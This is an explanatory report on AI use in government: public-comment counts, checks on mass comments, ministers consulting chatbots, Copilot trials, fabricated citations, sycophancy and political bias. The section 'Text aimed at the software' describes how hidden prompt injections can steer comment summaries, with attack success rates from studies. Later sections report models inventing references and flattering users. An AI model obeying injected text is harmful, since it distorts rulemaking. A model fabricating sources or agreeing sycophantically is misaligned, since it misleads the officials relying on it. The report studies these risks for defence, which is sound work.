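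They were investigating because of a proposal from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to give political appointees power over which research receives federal grants. On 9 July, four days before the deadline, the proposal had about 98,900 comments, according to Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments*. By the close, news outlets including the New York Times reported about 500,000, and McKenzie (2026), writing for the American Institute of Physics, gave the total as 496,769. If the 98,900 and 496,769 figures both came from the site's counter, the count rose by almost 400,000 in four days.

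OMB eventually posted 164,654 comments. In July, Marcum and Haddad had guessed that the real number was close to the roughly 50,000 already online. They were right that the total was inflated, but they underestimated the genuine response. Nobody has established who added the other 332,000. Some could represent real signatures on a petition, since the question was meant for submissions of that kind. Scientific societies had also built tools to help their members comment, which is ordinary campaigning.

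The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on the afternoon of 4 September 2026. Six days later it changed the description of the count to make clear that the total included unpublished comments. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, worked out the dates from archived copies of the site's code. They don't know whether their test prompted the fix.

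The agency left the old totals in place, including the million from the test. Marcum and Haddad also compared the comments received and posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. Most of the figures matched closely, but the table includes two that didn't.

| Proposal | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB grant rules | 496,606 | 164,654 | Numbers entered on the form, by persons unknown |
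| Bureau of Land Management notice | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mostly the July test |
| Maintenance order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Unexplained, probably the form |
| Copyright Office payment rule | 91,510 | 0 | Unexplained, probably the form |
| Environmental Protection Agency water rule | 121,798 | 2,095 | One posted letter stands for thousands of copies |

The inflated number would not have affected an agency weighing arguments, because the extra "people" had no text for it to read. But it misled reporters and their readers, and it could also have misled politicians deciding whether a proposal was worth fighting over.

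Comment volumes were also rising long before people had chatbots, so a large number of comments on a proposal in 2026 is not by itself a sign of AI use. According to Marcum and Paine, Regulations.gov published about 46,000 rulemaking comments a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. They attribute the growth to a few proposals that attract very large organised responses.

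### Text aimed at the software

Prompt injection is text placed in a document so that a model reading it treats the text as an instruction. It can work because a model receives the official's instructions and the commenter's words together and has no completely reliable way to tell them apart. A person who opens the document may not see the text, for example if it is the same colour as the page. A commenter might use it to make a weak argument prominent in the summary or to keep an opposing argument out.

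Tests on other kinds of document have produced very different attack success rates. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), 1,953 of 3,000 attacks (65.1%) succeeded against models that process industrial paperwork such as customs classifications and safety data. Attacks meant to falsify the content worked best, succeeding 74% to 97% of the time depending on the task. *INFUSE* (2026) covers models that carry out tasks with software tools, where the average success rate was only 19.6%. Newer models were not consistently safer. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of attempts against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano.

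Attacks on web-browsing agents seem to succeed much more often when the attacker persists. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested attacks on seven such agents across 1,024 tasks. Fixed text succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text in response to the agent, with up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

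The lower figures may understate the risk, even though a commenter normally can't see how an agency's model responds. The commenter could practise on a public copy of the same model, or submit many comments that each try a different way to manipulate it. Publishing which model a department uses is good for accountability, but it also lets attackers know which model to practise on.

The same test suggests that summaries are a fairly easy target. Attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 41% of tasks when the attacker only wanted to change its answer, but on 8% when the attacker wanted it to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. Limiting a tool to writing summaries keeps it from deleting an agency's files, but an attacker can still influence a rule just by changing the summary.

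None of these tests used public comments, and nobody is publicly known to have manipulated a government's summary this way. The design of the tool can limit the damage. Britain's Consult labels each response separately, so hidden text should affect only the labels for that response. Hidden text could interfere more when Consult proposes the themes, though officials might notice when they edit the list. By contrast, an official who pastes 200 emails into a chatbot gives each sender a chance to influence how the model treats the other 199.

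### Checks and the people they exclude

Duplicate detection is probably the best first step because it doesn't exclude anyone. A common method breaks each comment into short phrases, then divides the number of phrases that two comments share by the total number of distinct phrases in the two. If each has 100 phrases and they share 90, the similarity is 90/110, or 0.82, and software can group them as copies. If a model has reworded one and they share only five, the similarity falls to 5/195, or 0.03. Grouping comments by argument can still match the reworded ones. An agency can then answer the argument once and report how many people sent it, without deciding whether a chatbot helped.

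Detecting AI text is less useful. Kreps and Kriner cited detectors with close to 90% accuracy in 2023. If AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 comments, and a detector were right 90% of the time about both AI and human comments, it would flag 900 of each. Half of the comments it flagged would therefore be human-written. Detectors also do badly on paraphrased and translated text, and can flag some groups of authors more often than others, according to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026). Even a correct result wouldn't show whether a comment came from the farm worker or the pesticide maker.

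Statistical methods can estimate how much of the text in a large collection was written by AI, without judging any single document. Researchers used one to estimate that models had written or substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences after ChatGPT came out. An agency could publish a similar estimate for the comments in a docket without accusing any commenter of using AI.

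Filtering by length is a bad defence against fake comments, because a model can easily write two pages and many people write less. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) analyses comments on federal AI policy and leaves out those under two pages, on the grounds that they rarely contain much substance. That removed 10,452 comments, of which about 80% came from individuals and most of the rest were form letters. This may be reasonable for a study of how commenters cite evidence, but an agency that did the same would lose short comments that contain useful information, such as a farm worker's two sentences about the wind.

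Identity checks deal with false names most directly. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. They would still stop crude scripts, but AI can probably solve many of them now. A confirmation email is a small burden and would catch some borrowed names, if the address belongs to the person named. The Southern California agency is considering a secure portal for comments.

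Stricter checks exclude more people. A directory search that fails for 33 of 34 names is good reason to suspect a campaign, but not to reject any one person, who may have moved recently or be too young to vote. The Ohio developer removed anonymous comments along with the false ones, and some of the anonymous ones may have come from neighbours who didn't want a quarrel. The farm worker might lose her job if she had to sign her comment. An agency can often check the claim instead of the person, in her case by measuring the drift on a windy afternoon. It could check identity only when a comment's value depends on who wrote it, as with the one from the supposed social worker.

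Officials can estimate how many comments are genuine by contacting a random sample of commenters, but they need enough replies. If 100 randomly chosen people had answered the Southern California agency and 60 had denied writing a comment, the plausible range for that share would have narrowed to roughly 50% to 70%. Officials would need to phone people repeatedly, since those who ignore an email may differ from those who answer. Staff can also read a random sample of comments in full and compare it with the model's summary. This would probably reveal a large distortion, but it would usually miss a single manipulated attachment or excellent letter.

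Campaign groups could help by sending their supporters' comments together. A researcher who replied to the July post had audited attachments from 2005 to 2020 that were said to represent more than 99 people, and found inflated numbers only from groups that were not legitimate organisations. The researcher suggested keeping bulk submissions but requiring the organisation to provide something like a tax number. That seems better than making every supporter use a web form, which makes commenting harder and leaves officials with thousands of near-copies to sort.

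Federal officials are still working on how to handle mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The White House's regulatory review office began taking steps to do so in November 2024, according to *OIRA Takes Steps to Modernize Regulatory Comment Process* (Edwards, 2024). In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked for views on how agencies should process comments.

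Kreps and Kriner suggest that officials who want to measure public opinion use polls and more frequent town meetings. A poll costs money, but the pollster chooses whom to ask, so a campaign can't skew the result by sending more letters. An agency that used polls to measure support would also have less reason to demand proof of identity from someone who only wants to report a problem.

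## Briefing officials and ministers

Officials now use language models to help advise ministers on how to respond to comments on a proposal, and some ministers ask a chatbot themselves. Most advice to ministers, unlike bills and regulations, is not made public, so the evidence comes from leaders who have described their own use of chatbots, official trials of AI assistants, and published reports in which someone noticed a mistake.

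### What they ask for

Suppose a transport minister is considering free bus travel for under-18s to get more teenagers to school. An official could upload eight evaluations of similar schemes to a language model and get a one-page summary in a minute. A second prompt would produce options, such as free travel only in term time or only for poorer families. A third would produce a speech, or the questions that opponents are likely to ask, with draft replies. The minister could also ask the model directly, "Should we make buses free for teenagers?" It would probably give an answer, even though the prompt doesn't include the budget or what the government promised at the election.

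An official can check the summary against the eight evaluations but can't check the recommendation in the same way, because it depends partly on what the minister would give up to pay for the buses.

Speeches and parliamentary questions were among the first uses. RTÉ reported that in 2023 Mette Frederiksen, the Danish prime minister, told parliament partway through a speech that ChatGPT had written what she had just read out. Nover reports in *Britain's AI test-drive* that the British government under Rishi Sunak planned to try models for drafting answers to parliamentary questions, with a person vetting each one. Singapore's officials have a general assistant called Pair Chat and a tool for generating ideas called Ideathon. The Institute for Government notes that users can adjust how creative Ideathon's answers are, which is useful for a list of options but not for a briefing on the law.

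### Leaders who consult chatbots

In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often used AI "for a second opinion". *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes two of his questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" His tools included ChatGPT and the French service LeChat, according to Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role*. His office said no security-sensitive information went into them. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI based in Sweden, warned that a leader who relies on AI for simple things may become overconfident in it. Kristersson's questions were fairly good, though, because he asked for alternatives rather than support.

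The British case is better documented, because New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, under freedom of information law in March 2025. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on, what "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant, and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (Villegas, 2025) reports that ChatGPT answered the last question with a ten-point list. The points included limited awareness, worries about regulation and too little government support, according to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*. All the points are plausible, but most would apply equally well to small businesses in Canada or Spain. A government spokesperson said that Kyle's use of ChatGPT did not replace comprehensive advice from officials.

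South Korea's president went further and used a chatbot's answer as a public argument. On 21 October 2026, Lee Jae Myung posted a message headed "I asked Gemini" to defend his decision to have the heads of two new investigative and prosecution agencies attend Cabinet meetings. The answer he shared described the case against their attendance as sophistry that denied the president's constitutional authority. Opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that Kim Jae-won asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and Gemini warned that it could. Na Kyung-won, another opposition politician, accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question".

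The two answers contradict each other less than they seem to, because Lee had asked whether the agency heads could attend and Kim asked whether their attendance might damage trust. The president may well have the legal power to invite them and still be unwise to use it. Lee's office said he had only checked facts about the law, but the answer he posted also dismissed his critics' argument. It also left out relevant history. The prosecutor general had not attended a Cabinet meeting in the 25 years from 2000, and the police chief had attended only three, according to 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), which relays a report by the newspaper Chosun Ilbo. When the newspaper asked Gemini whether the practice was right, the answer was that such officials were not, in principle, among those who attend.

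Other politicians have revealed less about how they use AI. US senator Tommy Tuberville has said he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare. Donald Trump confirmed in September 2026 that he uses AI, but when reporters asked how, he replied, "I don't want to tell you that", according to Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*.

### How much time assistants save

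Officials mostly use assistants built into their office software. The largest British trial gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 staff in twelve public bodies in late 2024, and the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports the results. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares users with 2,535 colleagues without a licence. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) draws on diaries kept by 300 staff and observations of 11 people at work. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues' *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Japan is trying its own assistant, Gennai, with 180,000 officials, and AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026) summarises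 the first survey.

| Trial | Reported result | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve UK public bodies | 26 minutes saved a day | Users' estimates |
| UK work and pensions department | 19 minutes saved a day | Estimates by users and non-users, compared statistically |
| Japan's Gennai | 1.83 hours saved a week, or about 22 minutes a day | Estimate published with a user survey |
| UK business department, diaries | 1.3 hours saved per document drafted | Users' estimates |
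| UK business department, observed | 12 min 37 s to summarise reports, against 41 min 34 s without Copilot | Timed by an observer |
| Central Bank of Ireland | 33 minutes to answer questions on a document, against 50 without AI | Recorded by the participants |

Only the observed tasks were timed by someone other than the participants, and so few people took part that one slow reader could have changed the result. The Irish times are probably the most useful, because participants were randomly assigned to use the AI or not. The British daily figures are closer to survey responses. Users in the largest trial selected a range of minutes saved, and the Government Digital Service took the midpoints. It calculated that saving 26 minutes a day would add up to 13 days a year. The UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* called this "nearly 2 working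 weeks", though 13 working days is more than two and a half working weeks.

People also tend to forget the time they waste. Diary keepers at the business department first appeared to save 2.1 hours each time they brainstormed with Copilot. The saving fell to half an hour when the department counted as losses the time spent on outputs nobody used and on tasks people did only because they had the tool. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, though it had not collected much data on this.

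Quality depended heavily on the task. In Ireland, blind graders scored answers to the document task 17% higher when people used AI, and those who had done worst in an earlier test gained the most. But on a data task, the AI group scored 32.3 out of 40, compared with 36.5 for the group without AI, and saved no significant amount of time. The business department's observers also found that Copilot users were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel.

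Policy staff were among the less satisfied users. The Government Digital Service found that they struggled with nuance and with sources with several conflicting opinions, both common in policy work. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* found Copilot helpful for basic administration but of limited value for complex tasks. In a wider Australian trial in 2024, 61% of managers could not confidently recognise Copilot's output, according to the government's *Evaluation findings*, so a senior official may not know which paragraphs of a briefing to check more closely.

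All the British and Irish results are for software from 2024 or early 2025, and current models are much better at data analysis in particular. Official evaluations are slow to appear. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), which covers another AI assistant, came out 18 months after the trial ended.

### How an invented source reaches a published policy

An official drafting the bus briefing asks a chatbot for a reference to support the sentence "long journeys contribute to truancy". If the model isn't searching a library of real papers, it may invent a reference by combining a plausible surname, a real journal, a recent year and a title that closely matches the sentence. The official pastes it in, and a manager reads the sentence, finds it sensible and sees that it has a footnote. A designer then formats the footnote like all the others. After publication, other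 people can cite the government for the claim without looking at the footnote.

In August 2025 Newfoundland and Labrador published a 418-page school reform plan that called for ethical use of AI. Journalists at the Canadian broadcaster CBC found that it contained at least 15 references to works that did not seem to exist. One was a 2008 National Film Board film called *Schoolyard Games*. The board had made no such film, but the same reference appears in a University of Victoria citation guide, which warns readers that many of its examples are fictitious. The reference probably came from that guide, and a model trained on it could easily have reproduced the example without the warning. That AI was used is an inference, though a fairly strong one. The provincial education department acknowledged a small number of potential errors and said it would correct them.

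In May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that it cited seven sources that did not appear to exist. One was a paper on adolescent mental health credited to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she hadn't written it. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the references. The Washington Post then found web links in the report containing a tag that OpenAI's software attaches to citations. This is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT or a related tool, but the administration did not confirm it.

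Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a review of the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book she had never written. He found about 20 errors, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 the government published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte did not admit that AI had caused the errors, but it agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

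In April 2026 South Africa withdrew a draft national policy on AI after the news site News24 found that some of its academic references did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that the draft included AI-generated citations that nobody had verified.

Outsiders found the problem in every case, after publication. South Africa's response was the most thorough. In the American and Australian cases, officials replaced the references and said the substance of the report stood. That may be true, but it suggests that the conclusions never depended on the missing sources. Governments have also published poorly sourced documents without AI. In 2003 the British government published a dossier on Iraq with long passages copied from a postgraduate student's article. But that copying took some effort, whereas a model can invent 15 references in seconds.

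Fabricated references are the easiest kind of error to fix. Software can look up each title in a library catalogue before publication, and when a model searches for documents and links to them, a reviewer can open the links. Checking that a linked document supports the sentence citing it takes a person longer.

### Errors with genuine footnotes

Suppose three of eight evaluations of bus schemes found better school attendance, all in large cities, and the other five found no clear change. A summary that described only the three successes could contain no false statements and cite three real sources. It would still mislead the minister, and checking the footnotes wouldn't reveal the omission.

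Language models tend to overstate research findings. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to draw broader conclusions than the original papers. Typically, a finding about the people in one study became a claim about people in general. For example, "attendance rose in Leeds" might become "free travel raises attendance". Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made this more common. Many of the models are now out of date, but any writer can easily make this mistake in the short papers that ministers want.

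Local context often isn't in the documents. An official in a rural county may know that the last bus leaves before the school day ends, so making it free wouldn't help students. A model's briefing could include a question about timetables, but it can't include facts that no one has written down. In the Korean dispute, the missing context was a 25-year custom, which the law on government organisation wouldn't mention.

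Even when the facts are all in one document, the model or its user may not bring them together. The Irish staff with AI did well on questions they could answer from a single section, but did worse than their colleagues on questions that needed information from throughout the document, as a briefing usually does.

A model may also give a precise forecast without grounds, for example that free buses will raise attendance by 3%. An economist who wrote that would expect someone to ask for the calculation. In the business department's diaries, 22% of respondents said they had noticed false or misleading information presented as fact, and 43% said they had not. The second group may have encountered fewer errors or checked less.

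### Agreement on request

Ministers have always had to worry about officials who tell them what they want to hear. Chatbots can be sycophantic too, but a minister can't learn over several years which ones will give unwelcome advice, as they can with officials. The prompt often reveals the answer the minister wants. Suppose that three of eight evaluations found that free buses improve attendance. A chatbot told "Give me the evidence that free buses improve attendance" is likely to cite those three, while one asked "Do free buses improve attendance?" is more likely to mention the other five as well.

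*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments on how such agreement affects people's political views. The 3,285 participants held short conversations with chatbots about four political topics. The researchers instructed some of the chatbots to validate the participant's opinion and others to challenge it. People who talked to the agreeable chatbots became more extreme and more certain in their views, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and regarded them as unbiased, but saw the ones that challenged them as highly biased.

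The one-sided selection of facts shifted people's opinions, while flattery only made the conversations more enjoyable. A model that is polite and cites real sources could therefore have the same effect on a minister if it selects facts that favour one side.

The experiment doesn't show how sycophantic a chatbot is when nobody has told it to be. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured that for 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In their experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers about personal quarrels left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants also rated those answers as better. Personal quarrels differ from transport policy, and newer models may behave differently. But if users prefer agreement,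 companies have a commercial reason to leave some sycophancy in their models.

Officials can reduce the problem by leaving the minister's preference out of the prompt, or by asking for the best case for each side in separate conversations. They can easily test Na's complaint about Lee's question in this way. If the answer reverses when the question is reversed, it mainly reflects how the question was worded.

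### Models' advice against experts'

There is much less evidence on whether a model's policy advice is good than on whether using one saves time. *What Would an LLM Do?* (2025) is one of the closest tests. Pierre Le Coz and colleagues gave models and experts a set of decisions about reducing homelessness in Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana. They compared the choices and fed the recommended policies into a simulation to explore possible effects. They thought the models promising as a source of alternative policies, provided that local experts helped to adapt them. Agreement with experts is a reasonable first check, but experts on homelessness disagree with each other, and a simulation can't establish what would happen in a real city.

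The Australian Securities and Investments Commission ran a simpler test in early 2024. Its staff and Llama 2, a model from 2023, summarised the same submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, and assessors scored the human summaries at 81% and the model's at 47%. Llama 2 is far behind the models officials have now, so the result is a poor guide to how those would perform. The method is still good, and repeating it would cost a department very little.

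### Hearing more than the department's view

The best argument for giving ministers these tools is that official advice is often narrow. George Eustice complained about papers that offered three options, only one of them serious. A minister given such a paper could give a model the same evidence and ask what else other countries had tried, who would lose from the recommended option, and which findings the paper had left out. Kristersson's two questions would also work well. If the answer included the five disappointing bus evaluations, officials would have to explain why they hadn't mentioned them.

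This works only if the model has real documents to draw on and someone opens them. The model also has to supplement the officials, since they know about the last bus. Law professor Cary Coglianese told NPR that legislators who rely on AI too much may stop probing problems themselves, and the same could happen to a minister. But many ministers start out knowing little about their subject and have hardly any time to learn. Kyle called ChatGPT "a very good tutor" for things he struggled to understand, and a minister who can ask it basic questions without embarrassment may then ask officials better ones.

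Junior officials could also benefit. In the Irish experiment, the weaker half of the document group closed much of the gap with the stronger half when they had access to AI. A small department with one transport analyst could use AI to get a usable first survey of foreign bus schemes in an afternoon, leaving the analyst the rest of the week to phone the people who ran them.

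## Value judgments inside drafts and advice

A minister who asks a chatbot whether buses should be free for teenagers can see that the answer involves a political judgment, but many other judgments in a policy document look like technical details. For example, if a model drafting an exemption for small businesses defines them as firms with fewer than 50 employees, it excludes a firm with 60 that the bill's sponsor may have wanted to exempt. Every draft contains choices like this because someone has to decide whom the policy covers and which of its effects count.

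### A discount rate that decides the answer

In an invented example, an agency is considering a rule that would make builders raise the foundations of new homes near the coast. It would cost $25 million now and prevent $100 million of flood damage in 30 years. To compare the two sums, analysts discount the later one, which means shrinking it by a fixed percentage for every year of waiting. If the discount rate is r, the benefit in today's money, in millions, is:

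100 ÷ (1 + r)^30

At 3% a year this is 100 ÷ 2.43, or about $41 million, and the rule passes with $16 million to spare. At 7% it is 100 ÷ 7.61, or about $13 million, and the rule fails by $12 million. The rule breaks even at a rate of about 4.7%.

The right rate depends partly on facts, such as what the builders' $25 million would earn in another investment. It also depends on how much weight to give people who will live on the coast in 30 years, which economists disagree about. An official who pastes the costs and benefits into a chatbot and asks for an economic analysis may not think to mention a rate. If the model fills in 7%, it makes that choice for the official, and checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal this because the arithmetic would be correct.

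### How values get into a draft

The rate could come from several places, and different people are in a position to notice each one.

| Route | In the flood rule | Who could detect it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model uses the rate that appears most often in the texts it learned from | Researchers, by requesting the same analysis many times without giving a rate |
| Developer's tuning | Further training rewards answers that put more weight on costs to business | The developer, by comparing the model before and after tuning |
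| Standing instructions | A software vendor's hidden prompt tells the model to use 7% | The agency, by asking the vendor for the prompt |
| User's wording | An official asks the model to "show why this rule is too expensive" | A manager, if the official saves the prompt with the draft |
| Options listed | The draft compares the full rule with no rule and omits a cheaper version for the lowest-lying streets | Specialists and residents who know what is missing |
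| Defaults | An analysis template inserts 7% unless somebody changes it | An auditor, by counting how often officials change it |

Outsiders can rarely separate the effects of training data from those of tuning. Fisher, Appel and colleagues point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that the people who help tune a model can pass on their own biases, often without meaning to. Some developers publish some of their aims. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company has trained into its models, such as answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and respecting traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. These aims are reasonable, but they are also value judgments. Businesses that build products on Claude can configure it to reflect other values, so a department that buys a drafting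 tool from one of them can't assume that Anthropic's aims still apply.

The user's wording can determine the result even if the model has no leaning. In 2025, DOGE staff had ChatGPT assess humanities grants and state, in fewer than 120 characters, whether each one fell under the diversity, equity and inclusion programmes that officials wanted to eliminate. The prompt did not include a grant's merits as a criterion. Government Executive reports that this came to light through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer and policy adviser, warned that officials could just as easily tell a model to ignore every public comment that mentions race. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but it would be easy to prove if the prompt were saved.

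Defaults are harder to notice because they apply without anyone typing them. SweetREX treats deletion as "the default case", which is unusual mainly because DOGE wrote the default down.

### Whether models lean left

Researchers usually measure a model's politics with questionnaires written for people. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 two political quizzes and 1,540 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. They compared the models' survey answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. For example, if 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans say yes to a question, and a model says yes 70% of the time, the model is 10 points from the Democrats and 40 from the Republicans.

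All six models leaned left on all three tests. Their answers were closer to Democrats' on 57–63% of the survey questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 that most divided the parties. The researchers then repeated the 500 most partisan questions, adding a sentence that identified the person asking as a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats' fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, but rose only to 85–93% when the person identified as a progressive Democrat. By the researchers' measure of distance, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

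Törnberg and Schimmel think part of the liberal leaning measured in language models is sycophancy, because the models respond to an ordinary test as if the questioner expects liberal answers. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time.

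This explanation is plausible, but the added sentence, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", could also be read as a request to answer as a conservative would. The same pattern appeared more weakly when the questioner claimed only to work for a liberal or a conservative think tank, which suggests that this ambiguity is only part of the cause. The two researchers also accept that the default leaning is real. The instability may be the bigger problem for government, since two officials in one department could get different advice on the same rule if one of them had mentioned their politics.

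*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested the political leanings of eight openly downloadable Gemma and Qwen models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other features. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format changed the measured position considerably. When the researchers gave the models political personas, the effects on other tasks varied by task and didn't simply follow from the persona's political position. A questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence about which discount rate a model would use.

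Other researchers have used tests closer to the work of government. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) have models vote on proposals that real parliaments have already decided, then place models and parties on the same map. These proposals are less vague than quiz statements, although a party's vote may reflect a coalition deal more than its beliefs. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social budgets in Spain and Germany, and notes that earlier research had studied such decisions only indirectly.

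### Biased chatbots and a city budget

A leaning matters much more if it changes what people decide. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Each participant proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final decision. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The researchers had secretly instructed some of them to favour liberal or conservative positions.

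Participants shifted towards the chatbot's political views even when those conflicted with their own party's. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Participants typically sent about five messages in a conversation.

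Of the participants with a biased chatbot, 54% recognised the bias. The chatbot swayed them about as much as it swayed those who didn't, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The biased chatbots mostly used the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things. The conservative chatbot talked about safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about equity and vulnerable residents. A reader checking such advice for false statements might find nothing wrong with it.

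The researchers had deliberately made these chatbots partisan and measured opinions immediately afterwards, so an ordinary model would probably have a smaller effect on a real mayor. But in a separate task about unfamiliar subjects, even the neutral chatbot made members of both parties more supportive of policies that liberals usually back, such as multifamily housing. Its answers may have been slanted, or people may have found the case for more housing convincing once they had heard it.

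### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Evidence suggests that a language model can influence officials who write their own briefings and accept only an occasional suggested phrase, though this may feel safer than asking for advice. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant set up to favour one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely as those without help to write a paragraph supporting the side the assistant favoured, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

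A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech published stronger evidence in March 2026. Their two experiments had 2,582 participants, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* Participants wrote about policy questions while an assistant offered to complete their sentences. The questions included whether schools should use standardised tests, whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should vote, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports.

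Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that participants' opinions moved about half a point towards the AI assistant's on a scale from 1 to 5. Their opinions shifted even when they didn't accept the suggested text, and most didn't notice the bias or the change in their own views.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent their views from shifting. The suggestions also had more effect than ready-written arguments, perhaps because people who help to write an opinion come to regard it as their own. As in the budget experiment, the researchers had chosen the bias, and someone with ten years' experience in sentencing policy would probably shift less. But many policy officials are new to their subject, and an on-screen notice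 that AI may be biased seems unlikely to protect them.

### The developers' own tests

OpenAI considers multiple-choice tests too narrow because people mostly ask chatbots open questions. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, whose wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as whether the tested model states political opinions as its own or covers only one side. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138.

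In OpenAI's tests, neutral questions produced little bias and charged ones a moderate amount, with charged liberal questions having the most effect. Törnberg and Schimmel's seemingly conflicting finding, that models adapt far more to conservatives, came from a different kind of test. They changed who was asking and counted multiple-choice answers, whereas OpenAI changed the wording of the question and graded prose. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most people aren't asking about politics, so the figure is a poor guide to a ministry where nearly everyone is asking about policy.

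Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request for an essay defending one party's health policy and another for an essay defending its opponents' policy. A model loses marks if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. In November 2025 the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% and 94% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Claude graded the responses, but a GPT-5 grader agreed with it on 92% of a sample, and two competitors scored slightly higher than Anthropic's own models, so favouritism probably didn't affect the scores much.

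By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported a score of 98.3% for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for the previous version. The improvement came from humorous stories and requests to persuade the user, which have little to do with analysing a regulation. Anthropic said the original test covered mainly US politics and only single answers, not conversations.

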